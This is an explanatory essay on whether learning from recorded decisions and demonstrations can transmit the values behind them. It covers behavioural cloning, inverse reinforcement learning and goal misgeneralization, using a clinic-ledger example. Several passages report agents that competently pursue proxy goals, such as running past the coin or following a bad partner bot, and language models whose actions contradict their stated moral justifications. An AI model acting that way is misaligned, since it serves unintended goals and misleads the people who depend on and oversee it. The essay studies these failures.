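# Can learning from past decisions and demonstrations transmit the values behind them?

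## Decisions, and the values that produced them

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people care about from what they do, so that a machine can act on it. In an early technical treatment, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to infer the goal behind observed behaviour. A learner may work from demonstrations, which are examples of behaviour supplied for it to learn from, or from records of past decisions, such as case files, court judgments or bodies of old texts. Both preserve the content of decisions, meaning what people chose and in what circumstances. A value is what a decision-maker treats as worth pursuing or respecting, and it guides choices in new cases as well as old ones. To transmit a value is to pass it on so that the learner acts on it. Whether a learner can pick up a value from the content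 of decisions alone is an open question.

The word "value" causes confusion in this field. In a passage reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell distinguishes the everyday sense, which is what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, from the technical one, which is close to "utility" and covers the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell prefers to speak of preferences. The definition above covers both senses, since a nurse's sense of fairness and a diner's taste in pizza both show up in their choices, and both are hard to infer from those choices.

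### A clinic and its ledger

Each day, a nurse at a small clinic has one urgent appointment to give and two patients who want it. The nurse examines both, chooses one, and adds a line to a ledger with each patient's age and severity score and which of them got the appointment. The ledger has no column for the rationale, which is the stated reason for a decision. After 200 working days, the nurse is about to retire, so the clinic gives the ledger to a software team and asks for a system that can take over.

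In all 200 entries, the patient who got the slot was both the sicker and the older of the two, so "favour the sicker" and "favour the older" fit the record equally well. The two rules would lead to different choices if a 30-year-old with a suspected burst appendix and a 75-year-old with a stubborn cough needed the same slot, but the ledger contains no such case. Another 200 entries of the same kind would not help distinguish between the rules.

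Most people will guess that the nurse decided based on how sick each patient was. They are probably right, but they are relying on what they know about nurses, none of which is in the ledger.

### Why learn values from behaviour at all

If the clinic wrote its values down, starting with a rule like "sicker first", it would have to keep adding exceptions. For example, one patient may have gone home without a slot three days in a row, and another may be so ill that they need an ambulance instead of an appointment.

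*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes the general case for learning values from behaviour. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, but Russell argues that outside such artificial settings there is very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue the faulty version all the same. For example, social media algorithms with the objective of maximising clicks can learn to make users more predictable in what they click. Russell's alternative rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell relies on behaviour because "we cannot necessarily articulate those values and needs".

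In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) takes behaviour to include more than choices, counting inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures as evidence too. In an earlier essay for Edge, he gave a similar reason for optimism, that most of what people have written or filmed is data about human actions and, "crucially, about our attitudes to those actions". By that standard the clinic ledger is a thin source, because it records actions but not attitudes to them.

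The most far-reaching version of the proposal is ambitious value learning, which Rohin Shah defines in *What is ambitious value learning?* as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. Imitation can at best match the people it imitates, but a system that knew what those people wanted could do better. For example, a scheduling program that knew the nurse's aim might find a way to see both patients. Shah treats the idea as a definition of the goal, to be judged as if computing power and data were unlimited, and says in the discussion under the post that it is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

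Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also objects on principle that nobody can work out what ought to be done merely by studying what people do, because people could be mistaken, and someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from. That seems right, but whether a value is worth learning is a separate question from whether it was transmitted. If the nurse really did favour the old out of deference, then a system that favours the old has received the nurse's value, whether or not the clinic should want such a system.

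### Basic terms

A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, such as "Give the slot to the older patient." A reward function assigns a numerical score to situations and actions, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for values. One reward function for the clinic equals the chosen patient's severity score, and another equals the chosen patient's age in years. Maximising either one would have led to all 200 of the nurse's choices.

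Decisions also affect later decisions: the patient who misses out on Monday may come back worse on Tuesday. The usual mathematical description of such a chain is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (who is waiting, and in what condition), a set of actions (who gets the slot), and the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier. With a reward function added, every policy has a total score, the expected value of

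r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total.

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward signal and finds a high-scoring policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, in the simplest case one under which the behaviour is optimal. Usually several reward functions fit the same behaviour, which is called reward ambiguity. The severity score and the age score are a small example.

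Behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward function. Engineers train a system to predict the action recorded in each situation, and the system then takes the action it predicts. They can do this by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a program already trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A language model fine-tuned on the ledger is also a behavioural clone, but its earlier training text will have included plenty about nurses and emergency rooms. That text may tip the model towards sickness, although the 200 examples themselves do not.

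A clone has a policy for choosing between two patients for one slot, whereas a severity score still gives an answer when the clinic adds a second slot or a third patient turns up. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that behaviour learned by imitation can't be explained in terms of the ethical principles behind it. Their method learns a separate score for each value and a set of weights for each person. As in the clinic, correlations among the values made it harder to learn what a given traveller cared about in a simulated route-choice task.

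The planner is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Russell gives an example from chess in *If We Succeed*. A machine that assumed the loser's fatal move was perfectly rational might well conclude that the loser preferred to lose. Calling the move a blunder requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply that assumption.

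### Predicting, stating and acting

Suppose, from here on, that the nurse did decide by how sick patients were. A system might predict the nurse's next decision, state the value behind the decisions, or act on that value when it assigns the slot itself. People tend to confuse these abilities, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

A clone that relies on the age column gets all 200 entries right, and it will keep predicting correctly as long as the patients resemble the earlier ones. Yet nobody could learn the nurse's value from it. It may be unable to produce statements, and an engineer who inspected its workings would find "older" rather than the nurse's value. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about ethics tests for language models, arguing that they concentrate on predicting verdicts and neglect moral reasoning. The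 paper scores other abilities, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them and noticing when information is missing. It also objects to test scenarios in which the relevant features are already highlighted. The ledger has this flaw too, because whoever drew up its columns chose to record age and severity but not, say, a patient's distance from the nearest hospital.

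A fine-tuned language model can write an accurate paragraph about the nurse's concern for the sickest when asked, yet still give the slot to the 75-year-old with the cough. It could have written that paragraph from general knowledge of how clinics work, and that knowledge may not guide its allocations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 language models, found that some chose actions inconsistent with their stated moral justifications.

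An older dispute about AI risk also centres on the gap between stating values and acting on them. A comment on the forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* summarises the two sides. One side holds that language models turned out to grasp common sense fairly easily, and that researchers who had expected this to be hard should revise their views. The other side, which the comment identifies with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that understanding them is no sign of caring. Whatever one makes of the history, the reply is logically sound, since an AI could describe the nurse's priorities accurately and still not follow them when deciding who gets the appointment.

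These three don't build on one another, though. The nurse may have acted on a value for thirty years without being able to put it into words. And a system that acts on the nurse's value may predict the nurse slightly worse than a clone does, because when the nurse misreads a chart, the clone might repeat the mistake and the other system would not.

An agent can act on a value without having the corresponding appetite. In his Edge essay, Russell imagines a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot learns something about how much the owner wants coffee without coming to want any itself.

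### The divergence test

On the recorded days, copying what the nurse decided and following the nurse's value lead to the same action, so it is impossible to tell from a score on those days, however high, which of the two a system is doing. Telling them apart requires finding or constructing a case where they lead to different actions and seeing what the system does. For the clinic, that case is the 30-year-old with the appendix. It has to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases in the training data, because a clone could have learned the right answer by copying if the ledger had contained enough patients like that.

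Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran essentially this test on a video game called CoinRun. Their agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Both "get the coin" and "go right" had fitted every training level, just as both "sicker" and "older" fit every line of the ledger. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did far better.

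Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) later formalised the idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, a stand-in that usually leads to the same behaviour. A situation is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise. All 200 ledger entries are non-distinguishing.

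A few distinguishing cases may not be enough. Suppose a share α of the training situations is distinguishing, total rewards run from 0 to 1, and training stops once it finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no bigger than ε, training can end with that policy. If two of the 200 patients were young and sicker, α would be 1%, and "favour the older" would still match 99% of the ledger.

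The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They trained agents on three maze games, always rewarding the true goal. With a standard training method, the agents in two of the games kept following the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the true goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough, so there seems to be no general threshold. These agents also had an advantage over a system trained on the ledger, because every distinguishing maze came with a correct reward.

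The divergence test requires the tester to know which answer the value gives. For the clinic, that means asking the nurse about the 30-year-old or watching what the nurse does on such a day. There is often no recorded answer for the cases that would settle the question. Gabriel points out that behaviour only provides information about choices people actually face, and that rare cases such as emergencies may be the ones that matter morally.

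A pass also rules out only the rival explanations that the case was designed to test. A system that gives the slot to the 30-year-old is not going by age, but it might be going by who is in more visible pain. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" as the explanation for their agent's behaviour, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. In another of their games, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had made colour matter more than shape, so the preference came from the learner.

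One way to guard against such surprises is to vary many features at once, including those that should make no difference. Philosophers and Google DeepMind researchers propose this for language models in a *Nature* paper described by UAB Reporter (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the danger in testing performance alone the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The *Nature* paper calls for tests that use scenarios new to the models and vary the details. For example, a lie to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. The wording should also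 vary, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. For the clinic's system, testers would make the younger patient the sicker one, then change the weekday, the patients' names and their order on the form, and check that only the change in sickness moves the appointment.

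## What a system learns when it copies decisions

To clone the nurse, the software team first turns the ledger into 200 pairs, each made up of a situation (two patients, with their ages and severity scores) and an action (which of them got the slot). The team then chooses a family of candidate policies. This is usually a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and each setting of the parameters gives a different policy. For a situation s, the network outputs a probability π(a | s) for every action a. Training adjusts the parameters to make the following sum, the training loss, as small as possible over the n recorded pairs:

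log 1/π(a₁ | s₁) + log 1/π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log 1/π(aₙ | sₙ)

With natural logarithms, a recorded choice adds about 0.01 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%, so confident mistakes add the most. The trained policy is the clone. Each morning, the clinic enters the two patients' details and gives the slot to the patient to whom the network assigns the higher probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that language modelling uses the same loss, with the next piece of text as the action.

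Engineers normally train the clone on some of the entries and test its predictions on the rest. That test catches a clone that has memorised the ledger, but one that follows "favour the older" passes without an error. The nurse's reasons affect the loss only through the choices they led to. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), lists what to imitate among the questions a designer must answer, because demonstrations contain much that is irrelevant to the task. If the designer leaves that question open, training will still determine what the clone imitates.

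### Errors that compound

A system trained to copy a nurse's decisions may err in only 1% of the recorded situations but far more often in use, because its own decisions help determine what it faces next. A patient it wrongly turns away may come back much sicker than anyone the nurse ever left waiting. The records contain no case like this, so the system is more likely to err again.

A theorem by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), limits how much worse the clone can do than the expert. Let e be the probability that the clone departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations the expert encounters, and let each step of a task incur a loss between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the clone's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most eT². Roughly, the clone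 has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability e, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, eT² is 100, the maximum possible loss over 100 steps. The theorem therefore allows a clone that is right 99% of the time on the expert's situations to fail completely on its own. This is the worst case, and the loss is smaller on many tasks. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula, from a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, for a system that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the system's own last output, so one slip makes the following outputs wrong until another slip cancels it. For the same e and T, the formula gives about 29 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if errors were independent.

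Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a first clone on the expert's record and let it act. The expert then labels the situations the clone got into with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, train again, and repeat. The extra cost is now roughly ueT, where e measures errors in the clone's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. If the expert needs several steps to recover, u might be 5 and the extra cost 5. If a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the worst case is then no better than it was without the expert's labels.

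In one test, a human player steered a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space. Giving the clone more laps of expert driving did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a second test, a clone playing Super Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its record had no example of getting free from one. A skilled decision-maker's record will tend to lack the situations that the decision-maker knows how to avoid.

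*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. DAgger requires an expert who is available to answer, so the clinic could try it in the nurse's last weeks, but a team working from a century-old archive could not.

Later theory is kinder to cloning. Foster and colleagues consider an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a family of N candidate policies that includes the expert's own. They prove that a clone trained with the logarithmic loss above falls short of the expert's total reward by at most

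8R · log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of recorded runs and total rewards range from 0 to R. The length of the task does not appear. It can enter through R, since R equals T if every step can earn up to 1, and the shortfall then grows in proportion to T. The square comes back if the policy may also use a separate rule for each step, because N then grows with T too. The proof considers whole runs, asking how often the clone departs from the expert at any point, and a run that goes wrong costs at most R. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found no growth in the shortfall as tasks got longer.

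Two more recent papers suggest why practitioners still see error grow with task length. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning depends strongly on task length and did worst in harder simulations, such as controlling a humanoid or a dog. It suggests that the main cause is the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy, rather than too few examples. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman, Liu and colleagues consider an expert who slips at random and a learner that should match what the expert would have done without the slips. Once the chance of a slip per step exceeds about 1/T, where T is the number of steps in the task, the number of recorded runs the learner needs grows exponentially with T. At a 10% chance of a slip per step, for example, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 has no slips. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert about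 its own situations, the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially.

### Signals that accompany a decision

A clone can also predict recorded decisions very well but fail in use because it relies on something that accompanies the decision without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem, called causal confusion, with two imaginary clones of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first clone can reach a low training loss with the rule "brake when the light is on". When this clone drives, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. The second clone has less information but drives well because it has to attend to pedestrians.

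The clinic would have the same problem if reception gave a green wristband to whichever patient got the slot and someone added a wristband column to the ledger. The clone could use that column to predict all 200 choices, but when it had to choose between two new patients, neither would be wearing a wristband yet. Testing the clone on held-back entries would not reveal the fault, because the nurse had already made those choices and the wristbands would match them.

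De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang's team trained two clones with the same network design. Both received an overhead image, and one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
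| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone that was also given the car's recent path predicted human driving better but drove worse. This is probably because the path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. However, the collision figures vary widely, and Wang's team did not set out to test this explanation.

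De Haan and colleagues ran cleaner laboratory tests. On standard control tasks, they compared clones with the same demonstrations and network design, but gave one an extra input, its previous action. In the Atari game Pong, this input was a small number printed on the screen. The clone that saw the number predicted held-back play more accurately but earned lower rewards. Across the tasks they report, clones with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up.

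*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on this form of the fault, in which a clone that sees the recent past learns to repeat its last action. In a related case, a car learns from its speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped. More data does not always help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a controller that could reproduce part of the correct output exactly by copying one of its inputs, so the shortcut solved the training problem perfectly. The paper also mentions a dissenting view that such failures happen because the clone's actions change its own inputs, and that they have no special connection to causes. Whichever explanation is right, the paper calls these failures a standing hazard of imitation learning and notes that engineers have so far needed either a different fix for each kind or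 the more laborious option of going back to the expert.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. Each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs is a guess about what the expert was responding to. They then tested the guesses, either by running the network on different subsets and comparing total rewards or by asking the expert about the situations where the guesses disagree most. In the clinic example, where the two inputs are age and severity, the second method would mean asking first about the 30-year-old with appendicitis. On two simple control tasks, the first method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. It also improved the clones' play on the Atari games, where asking the expert was ineffective. *GABRIL* (2025) instead trains clones with data on where the human demonstrator was looking. All of these remedies add information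 missing from the original pairs of situation and action.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A car that never brakes has plainly failed, but a system can also fail while remaining skilful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for cases where a system received correct feedback in training and keeps its abilities in a new setting, but pursues a goal there that its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is an example.

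One of their cases is about imitation. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changed each episode. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In some episodes, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order but dropped out partway through. Nobody rewarded the agent for following the bot, although training included a side task of predicting the bot's position. Following the bot was a quick way to find the order, and the agent learned to do this and to remember the order after the bot had gone.

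Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that went to the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had evidence that following the bot was a mistake. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This ordinary breakdown did less damage, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties.

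The expert bots in training had always been right, so "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" had led to the same behaviour. This agent learned from rewards and picked up copying along the way, whereas a behavioural clone has no reward signal. A clone therefore has even less information with which to tell the demonstrator's goal from the path the demonstrator took.

Cases like this one show that a learner can pick up the wrong goal, but they don't show which of the possible goals it will pick up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question by training agents to reach an object in a small maze. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, which makes 12 possible goals. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then on another. The main analysis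 covers these 108 agents. Another 190 trained with distracting objects in the maze, for a total of 298. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals. They ran each pair 100 times and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

Training had not constrained these choices, but the agents made them consistently. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much like a chess rating. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct.

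Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. "Red" and "cross" fitted the first agent's training equally well, just as "older" and "sicker" both fit the ledger, so its preference for crosses came from the way the network learns.

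Earlier goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent that trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It correctly predicted the direction of preference for 87.7% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of the stages.

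The study used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and a single training run per agent. The preference for shape over colour matches earlier findings in networks of this type. The agents also learned from rewards rather than from records of decisions. If early goals also persist under cloning, they will matter most for fine-tuned language models, which have a long training history before they see the records they are trained to copy.

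### When copying is enough

Copying works well where new cases resemble old ones. Suppose the clinic's days are independent of one another and its patients keep coming from the same population. A rule that disagreed with the nurse on more than 5% of such days would have less than a 1 in 28,000 chance of matching all 200 entries. Even if the team considered 1,000 candidate rules, the chance that any rule that bad would match every entry is below 4%. "Favour the older" matches them all because it does agree with the nurse on days like these.

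The theorems on long tasks provide a more general argument for copying. Ross and colleagues and Foster and colleagues state their guarantees for any reward function, including one that nobody has written down. If a clone reproduces an expert's behaviour closely enough in an unchanged environment, it does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. The clinic could then get almost the full benefit of the nurse's values even if the system does not have those values.

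This holds only if the patients and the clinic stay much the same, including in ways that the clone's own decisions could change. The family of policies must include one close to the nurse's. The inputs must include the information the nurse relied on, so there is a problem if the nurse also looked at patients' faces and the ledger doesn't record what the nurse saw. The nurse must have been fairly consistent. Gammelli and colleagues warn that imitation may give disappointing results when the expert is inconsistent or performs poorly.

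A varied record can help a system handle new cases that differ from the old ones. In the ledger with two entries in which the younger patient was sicker and got the slot, "favour the sicker" can bring a network's training loss close to zero. The loss cannot fall below about 11 if the network applies "favour the older" with the same confidence every time. Further training therefore tends to push the network away from using age, unless it has enough parameters to memorise the two exceptions. The thresholds of 1% and 10% in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes suggest that the number of such entries needed depends on the learner.

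Experiments with agents trained by reward support the same conclusion. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents ran past the coin less often when its position varied more in training. Shah and colleagues studied a game in which agents collect apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had also experienced the periods without monsters, and in the 200-step test they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of that length.

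Varied examples can separate two rules only if they include situations where the rules lead to different decisions, and a designer has to think of those situations beforehand. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she would rather meet by video call, but the assistant might keep booking tables. More examples from before the pandemic would not have prevented this, because they would all have fitted both "book a restaurant" and "arrange the kind of meeting she prefers".

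## Several sets of values fit the same choices

The clinic's problem resembles one that the philosopher Saul Kripke described in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. He defined an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both "plus" and "quus", but the answer to 68 + 57 is 125 under plus and 5 under quus. More sums would not rule out every such alternative, because a sceptic could always define another quus with a higher threshold. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the person meant. A learner of values faces a milder problem, since the nurse may have had a definite value that the ledger does not reveal.

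The economist Amartya Sen objected to the idea that people's choices reveal what they prefer. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The first boy admits that he would have taken the small one, but he would have done so out of politeness and not because he wanted it. Someone who saw him take the small apple could not have told whether he was being polite or had a small appetite.

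Kripke's two rules give different answers in new cases, while Sen's motives can differ even when the choice is the same. A learner faces both problems when a hidden difference in motive would lead to a different choice in another case. With IRL, we can say exactly when that happens.

### The softmax choice rule

The simplest form of IRL, which assumes optimal behaviour, may find no sensible reward function for a driver who takes a slower road once in a while. Most current methods assume instead that people take better actions more often. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, meaning the reward now plus the discounted value of what can be expected to follow. The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, gives each action the probability

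π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where the sum runs over every available action b, and σ is a positive number that sets how random the choices are.

Suppose the nurse's reward is the chosen patient's severity score, the two patients score 8 and 6, and nothing later depends on the choice. The nurse picks the sicker patient 88% of the time with σ = 1, 98% with σ = 0.5, and 73% with σ = 2. As σ approaches zero, the percentage approaches 100%.

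Under this rule, we can estimate how much better one option is than another from how often each is chosen. With σ = 1, the logarithm of π(a | s)/π(b | s) equals Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), so an 88–12 split indicates a gap of about 2. If the nurse never picks the milder case, we can tell from the ledger only that the gap is large.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), brings together the rule's histories in economics and IRL. Economists derived it by assuming that people take the best action but respond partly to things the observer cannot see. IRL researchers usually treat the choices themselves as random. Both assumptions lead to the same formula, so we cannot tell from a good fit whether the other 12% of the nurse's choices were slips or had good reasons that the ledger left out.

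### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studies what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about when they chose a route. It describes each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the method has to find the weights.

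Earlier work had aimed for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator's. Any such policy earns the demonstrator's average reward whatever the true weights are, because the same weights applied to the same features give the same total. But many mixtures of routes share the same average features. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle selects the most even distribution that still matches the record. It gives each route the probability

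P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The method finds the weights as follows:

1. Average the features over the recorded trips.
2. Start with any weights, such as zero for every feature.
3. Work backwards from the destination to find the value of each road segment under those weights. The softmax rule then gives the probability of each turn.
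4. Work forwards from the starting point with those probabilities to find how often a simulated driver would use each segment, and so which features to expect.
5. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the record than in the simulation, lower the weight of any that is less common, and go back to step 3. Stop when the averages match.

Suppose a driver took the motorway on 80 trips out of 100 and a back road on the other 20, and the model's only feature is whether the route uses the motorway. With a weight of zero, the model predicts the motorway on 50% of trips, which is 30 percentage points, or 0.3, too low. If the analyst adds this whole gap to the weight, the prediction rises to 57%. The next correction is 0.23, and the weight settles at about 1.39, which gives a prediction of 80%. This weight also makes the recorded trips most probable.

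Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers, on a map of over 300,000 road segments, to train and test a model of route choice. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route on average. A model that assumed drivers take the fastest route averaged 72%.

Road maps suit this method because a given turn always leads to the same street. For situations where outcomes depend partly on chance, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) recommends causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in a person's choices, given what they knew at the time. The original method also counts the randomness of events, and Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards taking risks.

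The values an analyst infers also depend on the exact choice rule they assume. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a first turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. An older rule, which at each turn applies softmax to the rewards of the best route each option leaves open, gives the separate route one half and the others a quarter each. If drivers use all three routes equally often, an analyst who assumes the older rule will conclude that the two routes with the shared turn are better than the third by about 0.69 units of reward.

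*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which uses the causal version, calls the result "the least biased explanation of the data". This fairly describes the predicted behaviour, which shows no preference beyond those needed to match the record, but it is not evidence that the learned weights are the driver's own. Ziebart and colleagues guarantee that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator "regardless of the actual reward weights", so the guarantee can hold even when the learned weights are wrong.

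### Moving the reward without changing the behaviour

Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The new reward adds an extra amount for heading towards a state and subtracts the same amount when the person leaves that state.

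Along any path, each advance cancels against its repayment, except for the h(s) deducted at the start. The value of every action available in s therefore falls by the same amount:

Q_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

In the softmax rule, this multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, exp(−h(s)/σ), which cancels. The probabilities do not change, so r and r_h fit the same behaviour equally well. Each choice of h gives one such alternative to r.

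An analyst can build one rival reward without knowing anything about the person's values, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that state. This reward always fits the behaviour perfectly. To see where it comes from, let σ = 1 and let h(s) be V(s), the total value of being in state s, which is log Σ exp(Q(s, b)) under the softmax rule. The new reward is then Q(s, a) − V(s), which equals log π(a | s). A nurse who picks the sicker patient 88% of the time would get a reward of −0.13 for doing so and −2.13 for picking the other patient. This reward is equivalent to a behavioural clone, and its sum over a record is the clone's training loss with the sign reversed.

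A small example shows why the choice between rival rewards matters. A driver at S can turn left, which leads to X, or right, which leads to Y. The trip ends when the driver leaves X or Y. The true reward is 1 for leaving X and 0 for everything else. Let γ = 1, and let h(X) = 1 and h be zero elsewhere. The rival reward is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for turning left and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for leaving X, so the driver is rewarded for turning left instead of for leaving X.

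| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left at S | 0 | 1 |
| Turning right at S | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving X | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving Y | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for going left / right** | **1 / 0** | **1 / 0** |
| **Total for going left / right after a swap** | **0 / 1** | **1 / 0** |

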